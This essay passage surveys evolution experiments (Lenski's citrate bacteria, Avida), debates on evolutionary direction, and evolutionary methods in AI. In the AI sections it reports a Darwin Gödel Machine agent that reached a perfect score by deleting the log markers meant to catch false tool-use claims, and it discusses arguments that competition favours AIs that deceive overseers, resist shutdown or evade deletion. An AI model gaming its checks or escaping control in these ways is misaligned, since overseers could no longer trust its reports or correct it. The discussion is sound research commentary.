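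The first mutation may have been extremely rare, or it may have been ordinary but useless until other mutations had occurred. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tried to find out in 2008 by thawing cells from different dates and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations, according to their paper's abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. Cells from later dates did produce citrate users, but rarely. The team concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

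In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues inserted a switched-on *citT* into cells from many dates and measured its effect on fitness. Along the lineage that eventually used citrate, the effect changed as follows.

| Cells from | Effect of switching on *citT* |
|---|---|
| The ancestor and early generations | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
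| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

So the first step was probably slightly useful from the beginning, although the early figure is only just distinguishable from zero. It failed at that stage because much better mutations for using glucose were available, and cells carrying them would have outcompeted any cell whose only advantage was using a little citrate. The lineage then acquired mutations that made the step harmful. The new ability could spread once further mutations had undone the harm and improvement on glucose had slowed, because an advantage of 2.4% was by then among the largest available.

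Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that history had little to do with the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment. Their group grew another strain, K-12, with citrate as the only food and got citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's strain has a broken gene that keeps the second transporter off, so it needs an extra mutation that K-12 doesn't. They put the chance of getting both mutations at about 1 in 10^14, and about 10^14 cells had lived in the flask by generation 33,000. On this view, we would expect about one success by chance.

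A chance of one success per 33,000 generations fits the one successful flask, but at that rate the other eleven populations should have produced about 27 successes by generation 80,000, and they have produced none. The K-12 result is sound, but it doesn't show that history was unimportant in Lenski's flasks. As Leon and colleagues point out, when cells must use citrate or stop growing, a mutation that lets in a little citrate helps in any genome, and there are no competing glucose mutations. Minnich and Hovde have shown that *E. coli* in general can readily evolve the ability. In Lenski's flasks, it still depended on the population's earlier evolution, including the broken gene.

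### A complex function in digital organisms

Researchers studying bacteria have to reconstruct the path to a new ability from frozen samples. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues recorded every step of such a path using Avida, a software platform in which the organisms are short programs. Each program copies itself with occasional errors and competes with up to 3,599 others for processor time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and could only reproduce.

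Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The simplest function doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ. To compute it, a program has to use nand, the only logic instruction available, at least five times. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the simplest function.

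EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the second group produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was essential, because when the experimenters removed the reward for one or two of them, in every possible combination, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations.

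Fitness did not rise steadily as EQU evolved. In the population that Lenski's team examined most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. Of those changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. The 110th cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried it. Yet when the researchers reversed it in the first program to perform EQU, the program lost that function, so EQU depended on this harmful mutation as well as the one that followed. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it also destroyed at least one function that the parent program could perform.

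A sceptic could say that rewarding the intermediate steps rigged the experiment. The researchers reply that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate steps, which is fair. The experiment shows that selection can build something complex from such steps, but not how often they occur in nature. The citrate lineage, for example, spent some 10,000 generations in a state where the next step would have reduced its fitness by 5%.

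### Does evolution have a direction?

Both experiments show populations gaining abilities, which might suggest that evolution as a whole drives life towards greater capability. The history of life seems to fit this idea, since for a very long time there were only single-celled organisms, and now there are also octopuses and people.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that such a record requires no drive. Life began about as simple as it can be, so it could only become more complex. Suppose that a lineage's complexity rises or falls by one unit at random in each step but can't go below the minimum. After 100 steps, the average lineage will be about 8 units above the minimum, and the most complex of a thousand will be about 34 units above it. After 10,000 steps, those figures will be about 80 and 340. Both the average and the maximum keep rising, although away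 from the minimum every lineage is as likely to become simpler as more complex. The simplest organisms also remain, as bacteria have.

The biologist Daniel McShea developed tests to distinguish this kind of passive spreading from a driven trend, in which lineages tend to change in one direction. One is to check whether the minimum rises, as it should if the whole distribution is moving. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants, in groups far from the lower limit, and count increases and decreases. A third is to examine smaller groups within the complex end of the range. If the distribution within these groups also has a tail towards high complexity, the lower limit is too far away to be the cause.

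McShea applied the ancestor–descendant test to mammal backbones, scoring complexity by how much the vertebrae differ from each other, and found no tendency to increase. In crustaceans, however, Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found in 2008 that separate lineages had repeatedly evolved more varied sets of limbs, which looks like a driven trend. For life as a whole, the survival of bacteria fits Gould's account but doesn't rule out drives within particular groups. The number of different limbs or vertebrae also doesn't measure what an animal can do.

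Richard Dawkins made a related complaint in his 1997 review of Gould's book. He thought Gould should have measured whether lineages keep accumulating features that suit them to their way of life, and he expected arms races to make them do so. Faster cheetahs leave only the faster gazelles to breed, which makes slow cheetahs hungrier, and the cycle repeats for many generations. Each step favors greater speed, whereas the steps in Gould's random walk favor no direction.

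Arms races are a plausible mechanism for progress, and they don't really conflict with Gould's claim, which was about the whole range of life. But they improve particular abilities, and only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A gazelle's speed doesn't help it survive a drought. Arms races can also leave both sides no more successful than before (the Red Queen effect). Dawkins himself expected this kind of progress to stop and start again as lineages die out.

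Another reply is based on convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits. Gould claimed that if we could replay the tape of life from an early point, nothing like humans would appear again. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks a replay would turn out much the same except in minor details. His 2010 paper *Evolution*, whose subtitle calls evolution predictable "like any other science", points out that bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, evolved rotating flagella independently. Both groups also include species that live in very hot water and species that live in strong brine.

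Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) find in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that outcomes repeat surprisingly often among close relatives and less often as histories diverge. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses a long finger. In laboratory populations, changes in fitness repeat more reliably than the genetic changes behind them.

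Convergence is good evidence that some solutions are easy to reach from many starting points. It is much weaker evidence of progress, because lineages also converge on simplicity. Tapeworms and the Myxozoa, for example, both lack a gut.

### Which growth curve, if any

No single curve describes all evolutionary progress. The best-supported one is the power law from Lenski's experiment with bacteria, which describes a population getting better at the same task in the same conditions. Under this law, improvement continues for a very long time but at an ever slower rate. The exponent of 0.095 is specific to those bacteria in that broth, so only the curve's general shape might apply elsewhere.

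Even the shape of the curve depends on the circumstances. *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theory for populations recovering from a sudden disaster and tests it on fitness measurements from *E. coli* exposed to antibiotics. In this theory, the gap between average fitness and its final level shrinks in inverse proportion to time, so each halving of the gap takes twice as long as the one before. Unlike the power law, this curve has an upper limit. Gould's passive spreading produces another slowing curve, in which the record rises as the square root of time if the number of lineages stays constant.

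New abilities don't follow these curves. One population in twelve evolved the ability to use citrate, around generation 31,000, and nothing in its earlier fitness predicted the timing. In Avida, populations that started out identical and evolved under the same rules first produced EQU after anywhere from 51 to 721 genetic changes. Extrapolating a smooth curve can correctly predict average performance at a familiar task without predicting when a new ability will arrive. The growth of the human brain is a single history of this kind, and we shouldn't expect other lineages to match its rate.

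Three of the nine populations that Lenski and Wiser's team tested had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the others. These three were the fittest, but fitness typically varied by only about 5% across all nine, so the extra variation seems to have sped up adaptation only a little. Most of the extra mutations were presumably harmful or useless, and the beneficial ones had to compete with each other. The experiment doesn't test how much a hundredfold increase in directed variation would achieve, because its mutations are undirected.

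## Variation and inheritance in artificial systems

Most changes to AI systems, unlike mutations in bacteria, are directed, meaning that a person or a program chooses them to raise a score. The most common method is gradient descent, which trains nearly all large neural networks without using a population.

### Gradient descent and selection

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training begins with one set of weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would change as each weight increased. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

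Nothing reproduces in this process and there is only one model, so Lewontin's conditions don't hold. The arithmetic is still close to that of selection, as Frank shows in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). For a single trait, the selection term in Price's equation can be rewritten as

Cov(w, z) = Var(z) × b,

where Var(z) is the variance of the trait and b is the slope of relative fitness against it. In the earlier example, two equally common variants scored 10 and 20 and had relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. The variance is 25, relative fitness rises by 0.1 per point, and their product is the same 2.5-point gain as before. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by another number, but that number is a step size that the developer sets. When a population is tightly clustered around its mean, Frank notes, the slope b becomes an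 ordinary gradient.

Selection uses up variance as the better variant spreads. Once that variant is fixed, change stops until a new mutation arrives, however much further change would help. Gradient descent has a step size in place of variance, so it can adjust every weight at every step. But it needs a loss whose slope can be calculated, and it can still settle at a poor local optimum because the slope only describes the immediate surroundings.

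People say that training "selects" features of a model and that the market "selects" models. Dalla Riva (2026) distinguishes these two processes in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. If two states of the world lead to the same next words in every training context, a model can represent them identically without increasing its training loss. Users may later ask questions for which the difference matters, and competition between models could then favour one that kept the distinction. But this second process requires heredity, variation and selection among whole models, and a falling training loss is not evidence of any of these.

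### Estimating a gradient from random mutations

Evolution strategies are a family of methods somewhere between the two. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. In each cycle, their program makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then updates the original model:

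new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zᵢεᵢ).

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy scored above or below the average, and α is the step size. The update moves the weights towards the noise of copies that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below. The program then discards all 30 copies and starts again from the updated model.

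Because the Z values average zero, the average of Zᵢεᵢ is the covariance between score and noise, so the update has the same form as the selection term in Price's equation. But no copy has descendants of its own, and even the worst copy contributes, because the update moves away from its noise.

This average also estimates the gradient. Suppose the score rises by g for each unit increase in one weight, and the noise, of size σ, changes that weight by σε. A copy then scores about f + σgε, where f is the original model's score. Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many copies removes the f term, because ε averages 0, and leaves σg, because ε² averages 1. Dividing by σ gives g, so the slope doesn't have to be calculated directly.

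The derivation treats the score as a straight line, which works only if the noise is small. In a model with d weights, noise of size σ in each weight moves the whole model a distance of about σ√d, which can be large even when σ is small. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the average update converges to the gradient as models grow if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√d, some effects of curvature can remain. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit for some smooth scoring functions.

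That result concerns an average over infinitely many copies. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate the error for a finite number, using a single matrix of weights and assuming the score is locally linear. The expected squared error is roughly d/N times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of random directions tried. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 directions, d/N is about 560,000, so the error is about 750 times as long as the gradient itself.

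Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to raise the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5% on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses gradients, reached 32.5%. Earlier evolution strategies had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks.

The advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO is doubtful. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On Countdown, their GRPO brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 56.4%, while the best GRPO result from Qiu's team for the same model was 14.8%. The advantage Qiu's team found was therefore probably largely due to a weak GRPO baseline. There is better evidence that evolution strategies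 come close to GRPO than that they beat it.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain how so noisy a method can work. Most directions in which one can change a large model's weights make no difference to the score on a given task. In the few that do, the small pushes agree from cycle to cycle and add up. In all the others, the weights take a random walk, and after T cycles the squared distance they have wandered is about

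α²dT/N.

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about four billion weights on four tasks in turn, with α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 cycles per task. The formula gives distances of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, close to the measured 87.28 and 173.00. Nearly all the movement was random. GRPO reached similar accuracy after moving the weights only 1.00 and then 1.84.

Features that don't affect the score change randomly because each update relies on a finite sample, and they change less when the population is larger. This is very close to genetic drift. These changes can also harm abilities that training doesn't select for. Over the four tasks, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and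 fell 1.3 with GRPO, so not every unselected ability declined with evolution strategies.

Larger populations are now practical. Sarkar and colleagues give each copy a simplified pattern of noise that chips can apply efficiently, which allows more than a million copies per update. They trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit whole numbers, a format that makes ordinary gradient descent difficult. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained by gradient descent (lower is better). Kaya and Hashemi find that the simplified noise adds only about 0.1% to the sampling error for a matrix of the size above. But the noise can make the average update differ from any gradient, and in an example they constructed, the update pushes a model away from an optimum.

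Evolutionary methods are most useful where gradients are unavailable or awkward to use. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a model on how well its direct answer to a question matches a separate answer about its own knowledge. Standard training is poorly suited to this score because it works on individual examples, while the score depends on the relation between two outputs. An evolution strategy can still be used because it needs only the score.

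### Loops in which a language model proposes the changes

Random noise is a crude source of variation, and a language model can often make better guesses. Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve in 2025 to evolve computer programs in this way. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring program. One loop then has four steps:

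1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs and puts it in a prompt, together with some other good programs and their scores.
2. A language model reads the prompt and proposes an edit to the parent's code.
3. The scoring program runs the edited version and measures the result.
4. If the version is promising, it enters the database and can become a parent. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't narrow to a single idea too early.

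AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that frees up about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the same year, applies the idea to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. In each loop, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that solve a large share of programming problems and have few children. A language model examines records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the parent then edits its own program to make a child. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it solves few problems,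 so selection acts mainly on which agents become parents.

After 80 loops, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems taken from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent's ancestors included versions that did worse than their parents, as happened in the evolution of EQU in Avida.

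The language model's weights stayed the same in both systems. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that in such loops the language model produces the mutations, while the programs or agents evolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine became more capable by improving the program around a fixed model, but it did not produce a better language model to propose the next change.

Newer systems extend the same loop. Lo and Zhao cite AIDE² (2026), an AI research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results. They also describe how OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents in parallel in September 2026 to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents took about 88 hours to show that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and another 17 hours to write and check the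 proof in the proof language Lean. The agents shared partial findings, so a new attempt could build on many earlier ones at once.

### What directed variation does to Price's equation

The transmission term in Price's equation is usually zero or negative for a useful trait in an organism, because copying errors do more harm than good. Directed variation can make the term positive.

In the example with scores of 10 and 20, selection alone raised the mean from 15 to 17.5. If a language model also edits every copy and improves its score by 4 points, the transmission term is +4 and the mean rises to 21.5, higher than either parent's score. Selection alone could not have raised the mean above 20, because it only changes how common the existing variants are. If each variant had left two copies, there would have been no selection, but the mean would still have risen by 4.

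Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit improvements that a parent acquired during its lifetime, affects the same term. A child doesn't inherit the strength that a parent gained from lifting weights. But when a developer fine-tunes a language model and then copies it, each copy has all the changed weights.

How much of a gain counts as transmission depends on what counts as an individual. Suppose an agent drafts ten edits to its own code. On average they lower its score by 2 points, but the best one raises it by 5, and the agent saves only that one. If only saved versions count as individuals, the transmission term is +5 and there is no selection. If every draft counts, the transmission term is −2, negative as with ordinary mutations, and the selection term is +7. Improvement that looks directed from outside can therefore be largely trial and error, in which case it depends on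 testing drafts accurately and with few resources.

Directed variation is also of little use when nobody knows which direction will help. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, proves that in an unchanging environment, random changes to a fully trained model make it worse on average. But when the environment shifts unpredictably, a group of randomly altered models is likely to include one that suits the new conditions. Standing variation is valuable in organisms for the same reason. In his tests, the altered group contained the best model after about 80% of shifts. The tests used simple artificial prediction problems, so they don't show whether the advantage would justify running many large models.

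### How much inherited learning speeds up adaptation

Lo and Zhao quantify what Lamarckian inheritance and directed search add to selection. In their model, a lineage loses growth whenever the fraction f of its members that make the first choice differs from the probability p that this choice succeeds. They call this loss "growth regret" and show that it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from information theory. The KL divergence measures how far an assumed set of probabilities is from the true set, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of true to assumed probabilities, weighted by the true probabilities.

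If the first choice succeeds with probability 0.9 but the lineage divides evenly, so that f = 0.5, the growth regret is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

nats per generation. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) Compared with a lineage that divides 90 to 10, this one will typically be 69% as large after one generation and about 2.5% as large after ten.

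To compare speeds, they suppose that the environment changes and a new division becomes best. A small share of the population already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still follow the old one. Three things can happen next:

- In Darwinian evolution, nobody's inherited behaviour changes, and the well-suited lineage slowly replaces the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the badly suited lineage also learns, and each generation passes on behaviour that is a fraction λ closer to the optimum.
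- In agent-directed evolution, the badly suited lineage also generates variants of its own behaviour each generation, and an evaluator picks the best before learning begins.

In the main simulation, the best value of f changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new behaviour, and learning closes 10% of the gap per generation. Each agent tries one variant, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. The table shows the average number of generations until growth regret falls to a given share of its initial level.

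| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

Price's equation explains most of the Darwinian delay. In the first generation, selection raises the average f by only about 0.000003, because there are few well-suited individuals to multiply. Learning raises it by 0.02, about 6,000 times as much, because it acts on every individual at once.

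Selection catches up once the well-suited lineage is common, so inherited learning isn't always faster in the long run. Let Δ be that lineage's growth advantage, which is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. Under selection alone, regret eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−2Δ) per generation, and under inherited learning it shrinks by (1 − λ)². Learning is therefore faster if

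λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

Lo and Zhao prove that, under this same condition, agent-directed evolution is fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution is slowest. In the simulation, Δ is 0.081, so learning has to close at least 7.8% of the gap per generation, and it closes 10%. After a change from 0.5 to 0.9, Δ would be 0.37 and learning would have to close 31%. The worse the old behaviour is, the more strongly selection acts against it, and the faster learning has to be to keep up. If the change is as small as in the simulation but λ is only 1%, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to reduce its regret to 1%, more than the 145 that selection alone needs.

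The agent-directed lineage finishes ahead of the Lamarckian one largely because of how the model is set up. It learns just as much and also searches, and every variant it tries moves in the right direction, whereas real edits often make code worse. The comparison between selection and inherited learning is more informative because either can finish ahead.

Trying more variants per generation brings diminishing returns. With five variants instead of one, the time to reach 1% falls from 6.2 generations to 4.1, but with 20 it falls only to about 3.7, because no single variant can close more than half of the gap. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, trying five uses the fewest resources overall. The model holds the ability to learn and search constant, so it doesn't cover an AI system that becomes better at improving itself.

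### Fast search on the wrong target

So far, the evaluator has always had the right target, but Lo and Zhao also consider one that scores variants by their distance from a wrong target. Search and learning then move the agent towards the wrong target exactly as fast as they would towards the right one. Generating more variants speeds this up without correcting the error, and progress looks perfect by the evaluator's measure.

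For example, suppose the best behaviour is 0.9 and the evaluator's target is 0.8. An agent that starts at 0.5 reduces its true regret from 0.37 to about 0.04 but never improves further. If the target is 0.3 instead, each step makes the agent's true performance worse, and its regret rises to 0.79.

Natural selection can still rescue the population, because in the model it depends on reproduction, not on the evaluator's scores. If some individuals have the right behaviour, their lineage eventually takes over, but this takes longer when the error is smaller. With a target of 0.8, the population's regret eventually halves about every nine generations, while with a target of 0.89, it halves about every 660. The better-behaved lineage must also still exist, and a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring versions may have deleted it.

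The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a small, real example of directed variation. One test used special markers in the agents' logs to check whether the agents falsely claimed to have used their tools. Lo and Zhao describe how one descendant achieved a perfect score by removing the markers. The edit worked in the sense that it raised the score.

### When the language model itself reproduces

An outside program does the copying in all these systems. Hintze studied language models that reproduce themselves and found that whether they can evolve depends on what they pass on.

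A model that makes exact copies of itself can multiply but cannot evolve, because the copies do not meet Lewontin's first condition, variation.

Very small models evolved when each generation was trained anew and inherited its parents' copying errors. In one population, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, as selection favoured models that reproduced reliably. Hintze selected another lineage for its score on a simple game of catching falling blocks, and the score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. Traits that were not under selection drifted. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them. Even parts of the copying process deteriorated in the lineage that had mastered the game, because its fitness depended only on the game score.

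Models that passed on their weights with random changes did much worse. Across 400 populations with four different mutation rates, average accuracy on the same game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown, in which harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve other populations stopped changing because a variant that no longer mutated took over. The random changes affected the models' ability to reproduce as well as to play, and most changes that had any effect damaged reproduction.

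In freezing, selection can end evolution by favoring a variant that copies itself perfectly. The variant has an immediate advantage because it never has broken offspring, even though its descendants can no longer adapt. Selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms too, but drift and the resources needed for accurate copying keep those rates above zero, whereas the rate in software can fall to zero.

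These models were tiny, with at most about a million weights. Hintze also trained copies of a real language model with 0.6 billion weights, and the best copy kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. A population of good copies is impractical for now, because each one would cost far more to train.

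## Whether competition among AI systems is natural selection

Hintze's small models copied themselves, whereas companies decide which commercial AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. These companies compete for users. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this competition is still natural selection, and that it will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. His main critics accept much of his description of the market but reject his forecast about which traits will spread.

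### From competition to selfishness

The argument's two premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

For the first premise, Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems. The systems vary because many developers adapt them to many purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers copy weights and code, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some systems also spread further than others, for instance because they are more accurate. Selection is therefore present, and he argues that competition makes it dominant. A company that has a person check every decision its AI makes is slower than a rival that doesn't, so companies drop the checks. AI systems then take on larger and vaguer tasks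 and eventually design their own successors, at which point what spreads depends little on what anyone intended.

The second premise depends on how Hendrycks defines selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others and with or without intent. Lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense. So is an AI agent that breaks the law when it won't get caught, and it will outperform an agent that never breaks the law whenever an undetected offence gives it an advantage. An AI system deeply embedded in a company's operations tends to last because it is harder to switch off. A system that only appears useful may spread just as well as a useful one.

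Under this broad definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish, even if it does exactly what the employer asked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. Broadening the definition makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but it also leaves less reason to fear them. For competition to lead to catastrophe, it would have to favor more specific traits, such as deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown.

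### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but the conditions alone don't determine which traits spread. Dogs meet them too, and many breeds became meek because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Hendrycks supports his first premise with a definition of selection that includes breeding, but his second premise is about blind selection.

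Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. House cats are somewhere in between, since most choose their own mates. By this test, current AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this risk, and they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing freely and competing for resources would be a grave danger.

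Even if AI developers act as breeders, market competition might still push them towards dangerous systems that none of them wants. Hendrycks sees signs of this in the move from programs with rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines, regulators set standards, and courts award damages. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

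Aviation shows that competition needn't erode safety, but it's a favourable example because plane crashes are obvious. Customers can't punish a fault that they don't notice. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in too many ways for regulators to list in advance, and that developers can't see how their systems work. They point out that plant breeders long worked in similar ignorance. But some of the breeders' potatoes turned out poisonous, so controlling reproduction doesn't guarantee a good result.

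*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI systems submissive and flattering. It warns that flattery will confirm users' unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects flattery, but he lists it among the traits that could help a system spread at users' expense. The two sides disagree about whether to call this behaviour domesticated or selfish.

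### Where AI falls in Darwinian space

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian, depending on where they fall along several dimensions. These dimensions form a "Darwinian space", with textbook cases of natural selection in one region and marginal cases elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich use this framework and put particular weight on who directs the process. The table roughly places current AI development in this space.

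| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | Current AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High but imperfect | Copied files are practically exact, but a new version can differ almost everywhere |
| Reproductive specialisation | Eggs and sperm leave descendants, while other cells don't | Partial: developers build on stored weights, not on the running copies that serve users |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes usually have small effects | Uncertain, and developers can make large jumps |
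| Dependence of success on an individual's own features | Strong | Mixed, because price and distribution also matter |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Often from several lineages at once |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | Mostly directed changes |
| Selector | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Hendrycks's own example of Internet Explorer shows why the fourth row matters. Many users stayed with Microsoft's browser because some websites required it and they couldn't remove it from their computers, so its success revealed little about its quality. The more often products keep users for such reasons, the less selection can shape the products themselves.

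A population can be typical in one way and unusual in another. Bacteria pass genes between lineages, yet selection among them in the wild is blind. Which feature matters depends on the prediction. Directed variation strongly affects how fast AI systems improve, but whether they become selfish depends more on the selector, since a dog breeder can produce docile dogs from random mutations.

### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

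Some of these dimensions can be measured. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and modify. They reconstructed family trees from records of which model each developer had started with. They treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA, and compared models by the words in their metadata, giving rare words more weight.

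Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, so traits are heritable. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. Suppose a parent has ten traits and two change at random in each child. Each child shares eight traits with the parent but only about 6.4, on average, with a sibling. If the same two changes occur in every child, siblings share all ten traits with each other but only eight with the parent. Fine-tuning seems to be closer to the second case.

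Changes between parent and child models are frequent and go mostly in one direction. Licences differed in about 15% of 320,065 cases and tasks in 23%. Licences tended to become more permissive, even where that may have broken the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages had descendants that supported fewer, usually including English. Documentation shrank to about half the parent's length. About 30% of derivative models had documentation marked as automatically generated, so shared software templates may account for some of the resemblance between siblings.

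Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain these trends. However, changes between parent and child belong to the transmission term in Price's equation, so the trends are good evidence of directed variation but not of selection.

Family resemblance also doesn't show that success is heritable, meaning that the children of much-copied models are themselves copied more than average. In one family of 147 models, IBM's original model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their own.

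### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues renewed the warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They argue that AI development is moving from a "breeder" scenario, which corresponds to domestication, towards an "ecosystem" scenario, in which cheating, parasitism and deception arise even among very simple replicators. Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, has produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites.

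They also argue that imperfect control breeds resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose defenders delete 99% of unauthorised AI copies in each generation, but only half the copies of a new variant. The variant's survival rate is then 50%, compared with 1% for the others, which gives it a fiftyfold advantage. If defenders had deleted only 90% of ordinary copies, the advantage would have been fivefold. Strict control still helps by leaving fewer copies in which such a variant could arise, but the few that do escape it will spread faster. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the team therefore wants human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

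That would be hard to achieve where anyone can download and modify a model. Müller and colleagues regard such settings as more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced many different crops through their separate choices, without a central plan. He thinks varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one selfish type. The essay is the long version of a letter he published in PNAS.

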